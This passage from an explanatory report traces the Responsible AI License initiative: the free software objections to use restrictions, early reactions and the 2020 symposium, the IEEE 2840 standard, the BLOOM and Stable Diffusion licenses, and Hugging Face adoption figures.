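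How to detect violations was still an open question in 2025. In *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use Clauses*, McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2025) called such tools the natural next step and urgently needed. They had searched public repositories to see which licenses developers chose, examining 1.7 million models, but a repository's license does not show whether the people who download the model obey it. They also warned that people might grow cynical about enforcement, and the warning carries some weight because two of RAIL's founders, McDuff and Contractor, helped write the paper.

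In *Open RAIL-M Is More Unclear Than Scary* (2023), Kyle Mitchell, a lawyer who writes about software licensing, examined one of RAIL's 2022 licenses for AI models. The wording left him wondering how far the license was meant to express ethical concern and how far it was meant to act against unethical uses.

### The free software objection

The first RAIL licenses were not open source, because the Open Source Definition bars restrictions on fields of endeavor. They were not free software licenses either, because the GNU Project's *What is Free Software?* requires the freedom to run a program for any purpose (freedom zero). The founders accepted that their approach was incompatible with some open source licenses. Developers cannot add use restrictions to code under version 3 of the GPL, for example, although they can add them to their own modified versions of Apache-licensed code.

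The more important dispute is whether software ought to meet these definitions. Richard Stallman, who founded the free software movement, gives the fullest argument that it should. In *Why programs must not limit the freedom to run them*, he argues that use restrictions are either unnecessary or ineffective against the worst abuses. Fraud is already a crime, and a government that practices torture will ignore a license, while its courts will dismiss the developer's lawsuit. He also doubts that copyright law can support such restrictions, and asks whether readers would accept books with conditions on how they may use the information inside. The Ninth Circuit's example of the last ten pages supports this doubt.

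Stallman's practical objection is that developers disagree about ethics. One might forbid military use, another animal experiments, and a third meat processing. An operating system contains hundreds of components, so users would have to check each component's restrictions before starting a task. He expects most users to give up and use proprietary software, which would leave them with less freedom and prevent none of the harm.

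Contractor and colleagues recognized the danger of having too many different licenses. They hoped developers would settle on a small set of standard clauses, much as Creative Commons offers a few well-known options and a few open source licenses have become very popular. This would reduce the work of checking licenses but not eliminate it, since even a standard RAIL license would prohibit some uses. Moran added that many machine learning projects depend on a few main contributors, who could agree on restrictions more easily than the thousands who contribute to a project like Linux.

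But Stallman would object even if everyone used the same license. He compares software to a pen and argues that a pen's manufacturer should have no power over what people write with it, even if they write an order to torture a dissident. In his view, developers may decide which features to build but should have no control beyond that. The GNU Project's *Freedom or Power?* likewise describes choosing any license one likes for one's own software as a form of power over others, not a freedom. The founders of RAIL saw the same choice as a way to "democratize the definition of responsible use", because governments and large companies would no longer be the only ones to define it.

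The founders' argument about AI answers part of Stallman's case. A developer who wants to help doctors can leave surveillance features out of an ordinary program. Leaving them out of an image-recognition system is much harder, because the design that finds tumors can also learn to find faces. But this adaptability also makes the software more like a pen, and Stallman thinks the maker of a tool should not control it because it is so generally useful. Since both sides accept that the technology is adaptable, their dispute is over who should bear the risk.

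In April 2026 the Free Software Foundation (FSF), which Stallman founded to promote free software, applied the argument to RAIL by name in a statement titled "RAIL: Nonfree and unethical". Its summary, reposted by wxie (2026) in *RAIL*, calls any license that denies users their freedom nonfree and unethical by definition. Slashdot's *Free Software Foundation Says 'Responsible AI' Licenses Which Restrict Harmful Uses* quotes the FSF's argument that RAIL licenses do not require developers to supply what users need to control their own machine learning, including the training data, settings, trained model and source code. A developer could therefore call a system responsible while keeping its users dependent.

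This criticism is accurate, since the first source code license did not require anyone to publish modified source code. But the MIT and Apache licenses do not require this either, and the FSF accepts them as free. RAIL is nonfree because it restricts use, and the FSF's most direct objection to those restrictions was that they also stop people from using a program for the common good. For example, the RAIL clauses on inferring personal characteristics would block an auditor from using licensed software to infer race from names and so detect discrimination in lending.

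The FSF recommended fighting injustice through government and community support for software that respects users' freedom, and through strong copyleft licenses, which require modified versions to stay free. It also advised developers to entrust their copyrights to organizations with the money to enforce those licenses. RAIL's founders had likewise proposed outside help, with volunteer lawyers acting for developers who could not afford to sue.

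## How was the initiative received, and what became of its first licenses?

Few people outside the initiative wrote about RAIL in 2019 and 2020, and the reactions they published were scattered and mostly short. The controversy that Hecht had expected was slow to arrive. The Free Software Foundation criticized RAIL by name seven years after the launch.

### Early reactions

Most of the press coverage came from VentureBeat, whose newsletter column, *AI Weekly*, mentioned RAIL at least twice in 2019. In February, during the GPT-2 dispute, the column linked the licenses to fears about powerful AI and declining faith in open source. A later column cited RAIL as an encouraging sign that OpenAI was not alone in its restraint. The comparison is a little misleading, because OpenAI had withheld its model, while RAIL's founders wanted researchers to be able to publish.

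The law firm Slaughter and May doubted that the licenses could prevent harmful use on their own and thought regulation would have to follow. But it took them as a sign that developers had begun to see a need for legal controls. It also suggested that companies consider adapting their own legal documents, which was practical advice for its clients because a company that signs a contract with each customer knows who its customers are.

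RAIL published three testimonials on its website. Mary Gray of Microsoft Research called the licenses the first concrete examples she knew of that let individuals and groups restrict applications of their technology. Stephen Ibaraki, of the ACM's Practitioners Board and the AI for Good summit, called them innovative. Marty Wolf, co-chair of the ACM's ethics committee, cited a principle in the association's code of ethics about respecting the work behind new inventions, which concerns obligations to creators rather than preventing harm. The testimonials are weak evidence of wider support because RAIL selected them and all three people belonged to organizations close to the founders.

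A more critical response came from the forum of Numenta, a company that models its AI on the brain. One poster spent an hour going through the source code license on video, then decided not to suggest it for Numenta's projects (*Responsible AI License*, undated). The poster's main objection was that the surveillance and crime clauses would stop a general AI system from learning about people, because such a system has to classify them constantly. The text of the license supports this objection. For example, a chatbot that guessed from someone's spelling that they were British would be inferring their location, which the license forbids.

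The author also argued that society should apply such rules to existing human organizations first, especially in health care. An insurance clerk may still deny a claim that the license would bar software from denying. This is a good argument for changing insurance law, but the developer of a program cannot control what the clerk does. Finally, the author complained that none of the restrictions would remove bias from the data that AI systems learn from. That is true, although the founders did not write them for that purpose.

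### The summit and the symposium

The founders looked for support among other experts. In June 2019 they were invited to speak at the United Nations' AI for Good summit in Geneva, according to the RAIL Initiative's timeline. They also planned a symposium with the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) at Stanford for March 23 to 25, 2020.

In its call for papers, *Towards Responsible AI in Surveillance, Media, and Security through Licensing*, RAIL requested case studies of misuse and short position papers by November 20, 2019. "Security" covered military and humanitarian systems, and "media" included machine-written text and the targeting of people with propaganda. Version 1.0 covered neither weapons nor written text, so the organizers were already considering uses it didn't cover. They wanted participants to develop examples of harmful uses to inform new licenses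 for particular fields.

The pandemic forced AAAI to postpone the event, and the organizers held it online on November 11 and 12, 2020. Twenty-nine people from AI and law attended, according to Ahmad, Bagchi and colleagues in *Reports of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence's 2020 Fall Symposium Series*. RAIL's published program lists 14 speakers, four of them organizers, so about half of the attendees probably gave a talk.

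On the first day, Francesca Rossi of IBM gave an overview of AI ethics and Aviv Ovadya of the Thoughtful Technology Project discussed misinformation. Hines and Jim Spohrer of IBM discussed obstacles to licensing, including slow adoption and conflicts with open source licenses. The participants then listed harmful uses that a license might restrict. In one example, an employer could use lip-reading software designed for people with disabilities to monitor staff. Version 1.0 would probably not have prohibited this, because what people are saying is not obviously a feature of their identity.

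The symposium's second day was more about getting people to use the licenses. Casey Fiesler of the University of Colorado drew lessons from her research on Creative Commons. Ahmad and colleagues report that participants asked whether an organization should maintain a library of use cases with matching clauses, which developers could insert into a template. Participants also asked whether communities could enforce licenses without relying only on the courts. The symposium ended without settling these questions or producing a new license.

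The field-specific licenses do not appear on RAIL's timeline for the next two years. Version 1.1 of the source code license kept the original lists, so it included none of the participants' examples. The symposium did bring in at least one lasting collaborator, Joseph Lindley of Lancaster University. He spoke on the second day, and later commented on the initiative's naming scheme and wrote a paper with several of the founders.

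The founders also used the symposium to release their own paper on behavioral-use licensing, which RAIL linked to from the program. A peer-reviewed version followed in June 2022 at FAccT, the ACM's conference on fairness, accountability and transparency, in Seoul. Its eight authors were the six symposium organizers and two other researchers, Nicholas Vincent and Hanlin Li.

For the months between the two versions, the RAIL Initiative lists only the 2021 essay in The Gradient and a February 2022 workshop on ethical review at AI conferences. The workshop covered the same subject as the peer review proposal that Hecht and Contractor had signed four years earlier.

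### The IEEE standard

The founders' longest project was a standard for responsible AI licenses, which they developed with the IEEE, an engineering association that publishes technical standards. The association's standards board authorized the project, numbered P2840, on September 5, 2019 (IEEE SA, 2019). The RAIL Initiative dates the working group to January 2020, so the group may have formed about four months after the board's decision.

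The project also has two end dates. The board approved the standard on November 12, 2024 (IEEE SA, 2024), so its official name is IEEE 2840-2024. AI Standards Hub's *Standard For Responsible AI Licensing* (2024) lists that day as the publication date, but the IEEE released the 19-page document on May 2, 2025 (IEEE, 2025).

Approval therefore took more than five years. The founders had argued for licenses partly because legislators were too slow, but their own standard was not much faster. Developers could still use RAIL licenses in the meantime.

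Under the standard, a license must specify whether it covers an application, a model, source code or some combination. Licensors must include certain "required clauses" and define what counts as a derivative work, and they may add other clauses. The clauses concern a system's capabilities, the consequences of using it, and its areas of application. In the founders' licenses, a ban on inferring someone's religion restricts a capability, and a ban on setting insurance premiums restricts an area of application. Their later clause against damaging a person's reputation concerns a consequence.

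The "required clauses" are probably types of clause rather than fixed wording, since the project's scope ruled out requiring any specific legal text, according to the AI Standards Hub. The scope also listed violation detection, penalties and legal remedies as possible topics, but none of these appears in the IEEE's summary of the finished standard. A license could probably meet the standard and still be as hard to enforce as the first two.

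### Who used the first licenses?

There is no reliable count of the projects that adopted the 2019 texts, and the initiative's members have mainly studied trained models. Few developers appear to have used the source code license. In 2025 McDuff and colleagues wrote that existing licenses with use restrictions had "traditionally only been applied on models or end-use", although they also mentioned some instances involving source code. McDuff and Contractor, who co-wrote the paper, would have had good reason to mention their own source code license if it had been popular.

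ScanCode LicenseDB lists the source code license under the category "Proprietary Free", so a company that scans its software for licenses can recognize the text. The listing does not show how many projects use the license, but the adapted version on Rust Digger shows that at least one developer reused the wording.

The clearest early example of a company with similar terms is Edge Impulse, which makes tools for running machine learning on small devices. Its *Responsible AI License*, last updated on June 1, 2022, forbade predicting the likelihood that any person had committed or might commit a crime. The license listed facial features, social media data and other kinds of evidence much as RAIL's crime section does, so Edge Impulse very likely borrowed from that section. The license also banned military use, with an exception for DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency.

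In most other respects the agreement was an ordinary commercial contract. Customers could not copy or modify the product, and after 25 free minutes of computing time a month they paid ten cents a minute. Edge Impulse could monitor accounts to check compliance, and a violation ended the agreement automatically, so it could enforce its terms much as Blizzard did. On September 27, 2022, the company moved the restrictions into its general terms of service and dropped the separate license.

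In 2024 McDuff and colleagues named two other projects with similar clauses, the robotics platform GRID and rPPG-Toolbox, which measures a person's pulse from video. Both were described in papers from 2023. McDuff co-authored rPPG-Toolbox, so the toolbox is poor evidence that the idea had spread beyond the founders.

RAIL still offers both original licenses as samples, but its *AI Licenses* page first lists a newer set called AI Pubs, which has separate licenses for models and source code. AI Pubs is for researchers who publish papers, including authors at AAAI conferences. Researchers now have little reason to choose the older source code license.

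### From source code to trained models

The initiative's most influential license came out in June 2022, the same month as the FAccT paper. RAIL members helped write it for BLOOM, a multilingual language model from BigScience, a large research collaboration.

The BLOOM license restricts the trained model and leaves the source code under standard open source terms. This reversed RAIL's 2019 approach, which restricted the code but not necessarily the models people trained with it. The change made sense for large models, because their weights can cost far more to reproduce than their code. The essay in The Gradient cited an estimate of $4.6 million for training GPT-3.

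The license also covers models that people derive from BLOOM, for example by fine-tuning it (training it further on new examples) or distilling it (training another model to imitate its outputs).

Much like the first licenses, the BLOOM license forbids predicting whether a person will commit fraud or another crime. It also forbids breaking the law and spreading "verifiably" false information to harm others. The restriction on false information is easier to judge than the clause on "lies or propaganda" in the founders' paper.

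After BLOOM, the initiative had to decide which licenses counted as RAIL. Project members wrote in an article for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute that Meta had recently released several models, including OPT-175 and BB3, under licenses that also seemed to qualify. The members wanted each license's name to show what it covered and how freely people could share the work.

The RAIL Initiative published its naming scheme in August 2022. The letters D, A, M and S stand for data, application, model and source code, so a license that restricts both a model and its code is a RAIL-MS. The prefix "Open", which does not mean open source, indicates that the licensor charges nothing and lets people relicense the work, or anything they derive from it, as long as they keep the use restrictions.

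Under this scheme, the 2019 end-user license became a sample RAIL-A and the source code license became a sample OpenRAIL-S. Only the source code license has the "Open" prefix, which fits because the end-user license was for customers who run a finished product. The IEEE later recommended a similar naming system but left out the letter for data.

In October 2022 the initiative took part in panels on AI organized by the Open Source Initiative, the body behind the Open Source Definition.

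### What the Hugging Face figures measure

Hugging Face is a website where developers share trained models, and it records the license of each one. McDuff and colleagues found 209 repositories with RAIL licenses there in September 2022, about 1 percent of those with any license. By January 2023 the number was 4,035, or 10 percent, and a year later it was 41,700, or 24 percent. Only Apache 2.0 was more common. RAIL licenses ranked fourth by downloads, however, behind Apache, MIT and Creative Commons.

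Much of this growth came from Stable Diffusion, an image generator that Stability AI released in 2022 under a license adapted from BLOOM's. If someone trains Stable Diffusion further, for example to draw in the style of old botanical prints, the license requires the new model to carry the same restrictions. Uploading that model therefore usually adds another RAIL repository to the count. Stability AI's choice of license could thus produce thousands of RAIL repositories whose owners had never considered its merits. In January 2024, image generators were the most common type of model with use restrictions.

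The Critical Science Reading Group's June 2025 slides, also titled *Responsible AI Licenses (RAIL)*, list 77,022 models under OpenRAIL-type licenses as of June 12.

| License recorded on Hugging Face | Models |
|---|---|
| OpenRAIL family, no specific text | 37,240 |
| CreativeML OpenRAIL-M (Stable Diffusion) | 28,613 |
| OpenRAIL++-M | 6,239 |
| BigScience BLOOM RAIL 1.0 | 1,785 |
| BigScience OpenRAIL-M | 1,714 |
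| BigCode OpenRAIL-M v1 | 1,431 |

None of the named licenses dates from 2019. The first row could include a few copies of the source code license, since RAIL now classifies it as an OpenRAIL license. However, Hugging Face mainly hosts models, and the general label does not specify which license text was used. The figures also exclude code published elsewhere, so they cannot show that nobody used the first licenses.

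The number of RAIL models nearly doubled between January 2024 and June 2025, but their share fell. In their 2025 study, McDuff and colleagues found RAIL licenses on 12.1 percent of models and open source licenses on 61.5 percent. These must be shares of the almost 650,000 models with a license, because 61.5 percent of all 1.7 million models would be more than 650,000. RAIL's share had therefore roughly halved, even though the study also counted Meta's Llama licenses as RAIL licenses. The paper describes this as increasing adoption, which is true of the number of RAIL models but not of their share.

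The same study offers some evidence that developers still want to restrict source code. In March 2024 the initiative launched an online generator that combines ten mandatory clauses with up to fifteen optional ones. Over the next 14 months, people used it to create 308 licenses, not counting obvious tests, and nearly half covered source code. However, creating a license takes only a few clicks and does not show that anyone released code under it.
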